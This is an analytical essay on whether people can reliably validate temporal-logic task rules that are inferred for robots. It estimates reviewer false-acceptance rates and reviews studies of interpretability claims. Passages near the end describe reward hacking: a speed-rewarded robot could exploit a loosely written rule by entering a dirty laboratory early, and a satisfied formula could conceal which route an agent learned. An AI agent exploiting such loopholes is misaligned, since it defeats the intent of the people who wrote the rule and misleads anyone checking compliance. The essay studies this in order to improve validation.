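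The laboratory rule shows how one person's skill can produce either row. Suppose someone judges any single trace correctly 88 percent of the time, about as well as the LTL students did. The system shows them one random three-step trace that its formula allows, and they approve the formula if the trace looks acceptable. They approve the right formula 88 percent of the time and the loose one, F clean ∧ F lab, 66 percent of the time, because five in seven of the traces the loose one allows are acceptable. If the system's formula was equally likely to be either one, their approval raises the chance that it is right from 50 to 57 percent.

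Now suppose the system knows that one of these two formulas is correct and shows the person "lab, clean, lab", on which the formulas disagree. The person's verdict picks the right formula 88 percent of the time, up from a 50 percent chance before the verdict. The improvement comes from the better example, since the person's skill hasn't changed.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong number

Two reviewers can be equally accurate, but one's approval can be much stronger evidence that a formula is correct. For example, two hypothetical reviewers could each score 70 percent on a test where half the formulas are wrong.

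| Reviewer | Right formulas approved | Wrong formulas approved | A 50% chance becomes | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 40% | 67% | 33% |
| Strict | 45% | 5% | 90% | 69% |

The strict reviewer rejects more than half of the correct formulas, which makes the review longer. If the system keeps proposing formulas until one is approved, and one in five is correct, the strict reviewer reads about eight on average, while the lenient one reads about two. But two-thirds of the formulas the lenient reviewer approves are wrong.

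Approving more of the right formulas does little to make a person's approval more informative if they also approve many wrong ones. If a formula has a 50 percent chance of being right, approval from someone who approves every right formula and 60 percent of the wrong ones raises that chance only to 63 percent. Approval from someone who approves only half of the right ones but 10 percent of the wrong ones raises it to 83 percent. For a safety rule, reducing false acceptance should therefore come first, even if average accuracy falls somewhat. In their 2024 paper, Siu and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as saying that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than from errors in implementing them. If she is right, later verification won't catch most of the wrong formulas a lenient reviewer approves.

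A lenient reviewer's rejection is stronger evidence than their approval. If a reviewer approves 97 percent of right formulas and 63 percent of wrong ones, their approval raises the chance that a formula is right from 50 percent to 61 percent, while their rejection lowers it to about 8 percent. An organization with reviewers like this should take every objection seriously and treat approvals as weak evidence.

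### Rates from the experiments

None of the temporal logic experiments with people reports how often they accepted both valid and invalid whole formulas. In 2023, Siu and colleagues plotted right and wrong answers by type of case, but the averages they printed are consistent with very different acceptance rates. In the earlier example, people are right on 60 percent of valid cases and 30 percent of invalid ones. If all their wrong answers on invalid cases were approvals, they accepted 70 percent of the invalid rules, and an approval would lower a 50 percent chance that a rule is valid to 46 percent. If they accepted only 40 percent, and their other wrong answers were rejections for the wrong reason, an approval would raise that chance to 60 percent. An affirmation bias makes the lower figure more plausible, but only the acceptance counts could show which is right.

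The 2024 experiment allowed only two answers, which removes that ambiguity, but the share of rules that were valid is unreported. Whether a rule was valid had no significant effect on people's accuracy. If people were right 65 percent of the time on both valid and invalid rules, one person's approval would raise the probability that a rule is valid from 50 to 65 percent, or from 20 to 32 percent.

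The group that got feedback may have done worse. If roughly 80 percent of its answers were "valid", as the count of its plans suggested, and half the rules were valid, then its 67 percent accuracy means it approved 97 percent of the valid rules and 63 percent of the invalid ones, like the lenient reviewer above. This estimate depends on two guesses, so it is only weak evidence that the illustrative 60 percent isn't far-fetched.

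Counts are available for regular expressions. On the problem with the *a* and *b* words, the list included the right pattern. Of the 50 people without PICK, 11 chose it, 27 chose a wrong one, and 12 chose none or were unsure. On the dates problem, the list did not include the right pattern, and 32 chose a wrong one. If the list contains the right pattern half the time and people behave as they did on these two problems, a chosen pattern is right 16 percent of the time. If the right pattern is always on the list, a chosen pattern is right 29 percent of the time.

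When people used PICK and the list was hidden, 72 percent found the right pattern on the first problem and at most 34 percent ended with a wrong one on the second. By the same calculation, a choice made with PICK would be right at least 54 percent of the time. But PICK helped most on the problem with the *a* and *b* words. If the times problem replaces it, a choice from the bare list would be right 38 to 49 percent of the time, and one made with PICK at least 63 percent. These are estimates from groups of 50 on a few short problems, and the pattern language isn't temporal. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size, because a pattern for strings, like an LTL formula, is a finite rule about sequences. The size is less certain because readers may find traces easier or harder to judge than strings.

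### A second reviewer

Approval tells you more when two people judge a formula independently and both approve it. Suppose again that each person approves 80 percent of right formulas and 60 percent of wrong ones. Both will approve 64 percent of the right formulas and 36 percent of the wrong ones, so the ratio of the two approval rates rises from 1.33 to 1.78.

People who share a bias don't judge independently. Suppose half of the wrong formulas have a subtle fault that 95 percent of people overlook, such as failing to require that two events happen in the order everyone assumes. The other half have an obvious fault that only 25 percent overlook. On average, one reviewer still approves 60 percent of the wrong formulas. But two reviewers both approve 90 percent of the subtle ones and 6 percent of the obvious ones, or 48 percent overall, compared with 36 percent if their errors were independent.

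| Approvals | Right formulas that pass | Wrong formulas that pass | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Two people, independent errors | 64% | 36% | 64% |
| Two people, shared blind spot | 64% | 48% | 57% |

In the last row, the second reviewer doubles the work and rejects more correct formulas, but approval is no stronger evidence that a formula is correct. The first reviewer has already removed most of the formulas with obvious faults, so the wrong formulas that reach the second are mainly ones that look correct.

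In a worse case from the regular-expression data, the problem with *a* and *b* words, 19 of the 27 people who chose a wrong pattern chose the same one. Of all possible pairs of the 50 people, about 4 percent would have agreed on the right pattern and 16 percent on a wrong one. Only 22 percent of the agreements would therefore have been right, compared with 29 percent of individual choices. On the times problem, 31 of the 50 people chose the right pattern, so a second opinion would have helped. Agreement is useful when the right answer is also the popular one, but people can't know in advance whether it is.

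A second check probably adds more if it fails in a different way from the first. One person could read the formula while another judges distinguishing traces without seeing the formula. If the first person misread "until", that mistake wouldn't affect the second. Both could still misunderstand the task in the same way. None of these experiments measured how much such a pairing would help.

### Many small approvals

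Roy and Huang designed a learner that, after settling on a formula, tests it on fresh random traces that the teacher labels. They prove a bound on the probability that the learner accepts a formula that misclassifies more than a chosen share of traces.

If a formula must agree with the teacher on every random test trace, one that misjudges 5 percent of traces has a 0.95⁵⁹ chance of passing 59 tests, or just under 5 percent. The loose laboratory rule misjudges 14 of the 64 three-step traces, so a test on 13 random traces catches it 96 percent of the time.

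This bound limits how often a formula is both bad and accepted, not how often an accepted formula is bad. Suppose nine in ten formulas that reach the test are bad, each bad formula has a 5 percent chance of passing, and every good formula passes. Then 4.5 percent of all formulas tested are bad and pass, while 10 percent are good and pass, so nearly a third of the accepted formulas are bad. The starting chance matters here as much as it does for a single approval.

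The bound also assumes that the teacher labels every trace correctly. A person who mislabels 5 percent of traces would pass a correct formula on all 59 tests only about 5 percent of the time. The test would have to tolerate a few disagreements, which would also let more wrong formulas pass. Random sampling also weights a fault by how often it occurs, so a rare but disastrous behavior barely affects the result.

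### What a validation study has to report

Replacing the illustrative numbers requires separate counts of the right and wrong formulas people approved. When people choose from a list, it requires the number who chose the right formula, a wrong one, "none" or "unsure", counted separately for lists with and without the right formula. Prasad and colleagues give enough of these counts for two problems.

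A study should also describe the wrong formulas it used, because the false acceptance rate f is an average over different faults. In the access-control experiment, the researchers made the wrong policies by altering the right one, so that one allowed too much, one allowed too little, and one did both. People without PICK who chose a wrong policy seemed to choose the first two kinds much more often than the third, so a different mixture would have given a different f. Ideally the wrong formulas would come from the inference method itself, in the proportions in which it produces them, and the study would report how often that method is right before anyone checks, which is the p in Bayes' rule.

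Estimating the effect of a second reviewer requires each person's answers on the formulas they judged. Siu and colleagues must have had such data in 2023, since 62 people each judged 30 of the same 60 cases, giving about 31 answers per case. If nearly everyone approved the same few losing rules, a committee would approve them too.

The number of different wrong formulas in a study matters, as well as the number of answers. To claim with 95 percent confidence that a reviewer accepts fewer than one wrong formula in ten, a study must show the reviewer at least 29 wrong formulas and find that the reviewer accepts none of them. Thirty people judging one wrong formula would show only how often people accept that formula.

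Studies of people's own tasks also lack an answer key. Some days after a participant approves a formula, researchers could ask them to judge behaviors on which that formula and its closest alternatives disagree. If the participant rejects a behavior that the formula allows, either the approval was a mistake or they have since changed their mind, and the researchers would have to ask which.

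## The argument that logical task models are auditable, premise by premise

A person's approval would be strong evidence if logical rules were easy to check, and for about a decade researchers have described them as easy to understand. Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed a way to infer LTL rules from an agent's demonstrations in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017). They wrote that "the resulting specifications are interpretable" and contrasted them with learned reward functions, which assign a number to each situation and which critics had called hard for instructors to understand and correct.

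Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, learned formulas from good and bad traces. They state as a premise that LTL is "more interpretable than automata or other formal languages". They add that the wide use of LTL by non-experts supports this "in small measure", and they illustrate it by replacing the operators with English words, as in "Always have-key". Automata are diagrams of states and transitions that are often too large for a person to follow, so LTL could easily be clearer than an automaton and still be too hard to check.

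In *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) had two robots cook and serve hot dogs according to temporal logic formulas. The researchers describe their logic as "very similar to plain English" and argue that an interpretable reward makes an agent less likely to score well by exploiting a fault in its objective, which is known as reward hacking.

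Later papers use similar wording. In *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language*, Roy, Fisman and Neider (2020) aimed to learn "human-interpretable descriptions", and in *Learning Interpretable Classifiers for PDDL Planning*, Lequen (2024) calls his learned formulas "human-readable". Manganaris and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that formal methods could turn opaque robot policies into "transparent, reliable, and trustworthy" ones.

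The usual word is "interpretable" rather than "auditable". *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) argues that a learned policy for driving or medicine has to be interpretable so that people can inspect it before deployment. The survey means learned policies in general, but the same reasoning makes a readable formula attractive.

### Twenty-five papers without outside readers

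Siu and colleagues checked how well the literature supported such claims before they ran their capture-the-flag experiment. They searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. None of the 25 had anyone other than its authors interpret the formulas its method produced. Three cited social science research to support their approach, but none of them built the findings into its algorithm.

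The search behind this count would miss a paper that wrote "readable" instead, and it ended before more recent experiments on people were published. Even if the 25 papers were a random sample of a larger literature and none had run a test, about one in nine papers in that literature could still have run one. Most such papers also present algorithms, which can be useful without a user study. The count shows that researchers repeated the claim without testing it, but not that the claim is false.

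As far as Siu and colleagues could tell, researchers in this field call a formula interpretable when most of its numbers stand for something and it isn't too large, though nobody states how large is too large. By that standard, a one-line STL formula is interpretable and a neural network with millions of unlabeled weights is not. But whether people can audit a formula also depends on who reads it and what that person is trying to find out.

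To get from a readable formula to a trustworthy one, the argument needs four steps:

1. Every symbol in the formula has a fixed meaning.
2. A person who reads the formula, or a translation of it, grasps that meaning.
3. Someone who grasps the meaning can tell whether the formula matches what they want.
4. Their approval therefore justifies relying on the formula.

### Do the symbols have fixed meanings?

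Temporal operators such as "always" and "until" have exact definitions once someone has chosen between finite and infinite traces, so two programs that implement them correctly will agree on every trace.

A formula contains only the names of its propositions. In the standard arrangement, which Manganaris and colleagues describe, a labeling function gives the names their meaning by taking each state of the system and returning the propositions that are true in it. In the hot dog experiment, the serving robot's rule was to serve eventually, but not until it detected a hot dog and a customer, which has the same form as the laboratory rule. Li and colleagues explain that the robot counted a customer as present when a green plate was inside a marked region. Someone who reads "customer" in the formula will think of a person, and the formula doesn't show that the word refers to a plate.

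The word "clean" has a similar problem. In the laboratory rule it is true at the step when someone finishes cleaning, but a reader could take it to mean that the laboratory is currently clean. If the laboratory is already clean at the start, the robot can enter immediately under the second meaning but must wait for the next cleaning under the first. Two readers who both understand "until" could therefore still disagree about when the robot may enter.

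The robot's behavior also depends on how its planner treats a formula it can't fully satisfy. Kasenberg and Scheutz simulated a vacuum cleaner whose intended rule was G((X vacuum) U roomClean), roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". Its battery was too small to finish without recharging, so the planner minimized the violation. The planner counted how many steps would have to be skipped for the rest of the behavior to satisfy the rule, giving later steps less weight. The three demonstrations were identical and lasted ten steps, and the room was still slightly dirty at the end.

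From these demonstrations, the inference method returned G roomClean ("the room is always clean") in all 20 runs, whichever of two scoring methods it used. It never returned the intended rule, because GF roomClean ("the room is clean again and again") was shorter and fit better. Read literally, "the room is always clean" is false of every demonstration, since the room was never clean. But Kasenberg and Scheutz report that this formula generates the same behavior as the intended rule and arguably describes the agent better. An LTL expert who didn't know about the skipped steps would have good reason to reject the formula, even though it produces the intended behavior.

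### Do readers grasp the meaning?

People often understand LTL formulas, but not reliably, as the studies of LTL misconceptions showed. Translating the operators into words, as Camacho and McIlraith suggest, helps people who have forgotten what G stands for. It helps less with "until", because some readers take the English word to mean a different rule.

"Then" is also less clear than it seems. Li and colleagues define "φ₁ then φ₂" as φ₁ ∧ XF φ₂, so φ₁ holds now and φ₂ holds at some later step. Their recipe includes waiting five minutes for the sausage to cook and then putting it on the bun. The definition alone doesn't forbid putting the sausage on the bun before the wait as well, so a robot could put it there raw, return it to the grill, wait five minutes and put it on the bun again.

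The English in research papers also makes formulas look easier than they are. Siu and colleagues point out that researchers usually translate the formulas by hand. They know what each rule is supposed to do, so their English tends to express the intention. A robot's owner would get the formula, or a translation by a program that doesn't know the intention.

A defender can reply that trained people should do the reading, and trained readers did do somewhat better in the LTL and capture-the-flag studies. But Siu and colleagues conclude that even the narrower claim that trained people can use formal specifications to validate a system lacks good evidence. In the regular-expression study by Prasad and colleagues, people who regularly used the notation and only read the patterns still made mistakes. None of these studies tested engineers who check rules for the same system every day, and they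 may well do much better.

Even an expert who understands the formula has to learn from the nurse or homeowner what the robot should do. People leave things out when they describe their own tasks, as nearly all the participants in the box study did when they didn't mention the box. Bringing in an expert therefore makes misreadings less likely but adds a step where unstated requirements can get lost.

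### Can someone who understands the rule tell whether it matches?

This step has the weakest support. In the 2024 experiment, people could often draw plans that obeyed a rule and still approve the rule when other plans that obeyed it would lose. People can know what each clause requires without knowing everything the clauses allow together.

Some inference methods depend on people's ability to validate formulas but don't test it. Camacho and McIlraith describe a learner that proposes the smallest formula consistent with its examples and asks an oracle whether the formula is equivalent to the target. If it isn't, the oracle supplies a trace on which the two differ, and the learner tries again. By definition, the oracle has access to the target and always answers correctly.

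If a person takes the oracle's place, the learner stops at the first formula the person accepts. It starts with the smallest formulas, so it may propose many wrong ones before the right one. Someone who accepts only one wrong formula in ten, which would be far better than the participants in these experiments seem to have done, has a 35 percent chance of rejecting ten wrong formulas in a row. A method guaranteed to find the right formula with a perfect oracle could therefore usually stop too early with a careful person.

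The match also depends on the building the robot works in. "The room is always clean" and the vacuum cleaner's intended rule lead to the same behavior in the simulated room, where vacuuming is the only way to remove dirt. In a house where the robot could also push dirt into the hallway, the shorter rule would allow that. A person who approved the shorter rule after watching the robot in the simulated room would be right about that room, but their approval wouldn't carry over to the house.

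### Does approval justify reliance?

The available evidence suggests that one person's approval often adds little. Even if someone correctly approves a formula that is exactly what they want, the robot can still break the rule as they understand it.

One cause is a detection error. The rule (¬lab U clean) ∧ F lab lets the robot in as soon as *clean* becomes true. Suppose the robot relies on a camera that has an independent 2 percent chance at each step of wrongly reporting that cleaning is finished. If cleaning actually takes 50 steps, the robot has a 64 percent chance of getting a false report first and entering a dirty laboratory. A real camera's errors tend to come in runs, so the true figure would differ, but a rule that depends on the first detection is sensitive to even rare false alarms.

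Checking the robot's records won't reveal the problem, because the log contains the labels. It shows a cleaning followed by a visit, so a program that compares the log with the formula will correctly report that the rule held. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) makes the general point, for robots trained by trial and error, that a formula can refer to what happens in the environment only through the labels. A designer could make the camera more reliable by requiring several matching images in a row, but that requirement would be in the detector's code, and nobody reading the formula would see it.

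Bacchiani also warns against reading too much into a satisfied rule, which he calls "a test, not an assurance argument". His example is a simulated agent that has to reach a goal and avoid holes, and must eventually visit a reset square if it ever steps on an activation square:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Two routes reach the goal safely in eight moves. One crosses the activation square and later the reset square, while the other avoids the activation square. Both satisfy the formula, so a report of perfect satisfaction doesn't show which route the agent took. Someone who approved the reset clause and then saw that report might assume the agent had learned to reset, when it may never have needed to.

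Good behavior can also hide a mistaken approval. Bacchiani proves that if a policy always satisfies a strict rule that implies a looser one, the policy is optimal under both when the agent is rewarded for satisfying the rule. A robot that always waits for the cleaners is therefore optimal under both the intended laboratory rule and the loose one, F clean ∧ F lab. If training on the loose rule produces this robot, its behavior won't reveal that someone approved the wrong formula. After retraining with a different random seed, the robot might enter without waiting for the cleaners.

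Li and colleagues' argument that a readable objective makes reward hacking less likely therefore holds only if a reader finds the loophole before the agent does. Under F clean ∧ F lab, the fastest way to finish is to enter the laboratory first and wait there for the cleaners. A reader who assumes that cleaning comes first will miss this behavior, which a robot rewarded for speed would learn.

### Reading alone and reading with tools

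"Auditable" can mean that a person can find the faults by reading or that a person can find them with a program's help. The studies of misreadings and the 2023 capture-the-flag experiment provide evidence against auditability in the first sense. They provide much less evidence about the second, because their participants had no program that could search for faults.

The defense based on tools is strong in principle. A model checker can answer a precise question about a formula, such as whether it guarantees that the robot never enters the lab before a cleaning. For F clean ∧ F lab, it would return a counterexample like "lab, clean, lab" almost immediately. When a system is too complex to check every run, Manganaris and colleagues describe falsification as an alternative, in which a program searches for a violation but may not find one. Either way, someone has to think of the question, and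 a packer who doesn't think to mention that objects go inside the box is unlikely to ask whether the rules keep them there.

Other checks can be run without asking anyone a question. Bacchiani's test for idle clauses replaces part of a formula with a constant that makes the formula harder to satisfy, then checks whether a successful behavior still passes. For example, replacing "visit the reset square" with "false" turns the reset clause into "never step on the activation square". The route that avoids the activation square still passes, so the reset requirement had no effect on whether that route passed.

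His audit also checks whether weakening a part, for example by deleting a clause, leaves the rule unchanged in the given environment. He uses this to rule out training experiments that couldn't show anything, but it could also help a person validate a rule. The next table applies these two checks, and PICK's comparison with rival formulas, to some earlier mistakes.

| Fault | Search for idle parts | Delete a clause and compare | Compare with rival formulas |
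|---|---|---|---|
| F clean ∧ F lab leaves out the order | Misses it | Gives a clue only if the cleaners always come | Finds it if the ordered rule is a candidate |
| ¬stairs ∧ F door leaves out "always" | Misses it | Finds it if the robot never starts on the stairs | Finds it if the "always" version is a candidate |
| G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), meant as "red blinks", keeps red off on finite traces | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it if a candidate lets red blink |
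| The rule is right, but the camera misreports *clean* | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

In the stairs example, deleting ¬stairs changes nothing if the robot always starts elsewhere. The program could then tell the person that their stairs clause never forbids anything, which should prompt them to recheck it. The search for idle parts misses this fault because the formula does require ¬stairs at the first step. That search does find the blinking fault, because only traces in which red never comes on satisfy the formula, so the part about blinking is never used. Deleting ¬red exposes the same fault, because the shorter rule still requires another red step two steps after every red one, which also keeps red off.

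None of these checks detects a faulty camera, because they all work on the labels. They are also weak at detecting missing clauses. They test the clauses that are present, and comparing formulas reveals a missing clause only if a competing formula contains it.

There is some evidence that tools help people in practice. Novices using PICK chose the right LTL formula about as often as trained people had written it in earlier studies. In the experiments on regular expressions and access policies, PICK users did better than people who only read the candidates. But in the 2024 experiment, people who had a program check whether their plans obeyed the rule were not significantly more accurate than those who only read the rules. That program checked only the plans people thought of, whereas PICK finds the revealing behaviors itself.

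If the tools are what make a formula auditable, then readability is no longer the main reason to use logic, as PICK's results with hidden formulas suggested. A system would then have to provide those tools before its rules could be called auditable. Being able to calculate where two rules differ is still an advantage, but it supports a different claim from the one in these papers' titles.

### Compared with a learned reward function

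Even if people often misjudge formulas, formulas could still be the better choice if people misjudge learned reward functions more. Kasenberg and Scheutz present formulas as an answer to the complaint that people can't easily understand or correct learned rewards, but they didn't test this on people. The experiments by Greenman, Siu and Prasad and their colleagues didn't compare learned reward functions with formulas for the same task, so they don't show which one people judge more accurately.

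Whether a logical rule is easier to audit than a reward function probably depends on the reward. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a reward function could express the rules in both of their simulations, and that standard methods would probably learn it faster. For the vacuum cleaner, it would give a high reward whenever the room is clean, which is as easy to read as G roomClean. But if a reward is stored in a large neural network, nobody can read its intended meaning from the weights.

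In their other simulation, an agent tried at every step to reach a good state, with a 1 percent chance of success each time. The method that considered only what happened, not what the agent tried to do, returned the formula "always false" in 18 of 20 runs. No behavior can satisfy that formula, so anyone who can read it will see that the inference went wrong. The same failure in a neural network might go unnoticed until the robot behaved strangely.

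Formulas also have an advantage on tasks where order matters. A reward that depends only on the current situation can't penalize entering the laboratory before the cleaning unless the situation records whether the cleaning has happened. In a formula, the order is a separate clause, so a person can point to it, delete it or notice that it is missing.

A person can also correct a formula more directly than a network, since adding ¬lab U clean repairs the loose laboratory rule without new demonstrations. But the person would have to write the clause correctly, and even people trained in LTL often fail to do that. It would be safer to let the user reject the trace "lab, clean, lab" and have the program propose the repair.

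Much of this help doesn't require logic. A system could show people behaviors that a learned reward scores highly and ask whether they are acceptable, or search for behaviors that two learned rewards rank differently. But if the rewards are neural networks, a search that finds no difference usually doesn't prove that there is none. For LTL, a program can prove that two formulas are equivalent or produce a trace that satisfies only one of them. To measure how much this difference helps people catch faults, researchers could plant the same fault in a formula and in a learned reward for one task, give each to a separate group with the best available tools, and count how many people in each group approve the faulty version.
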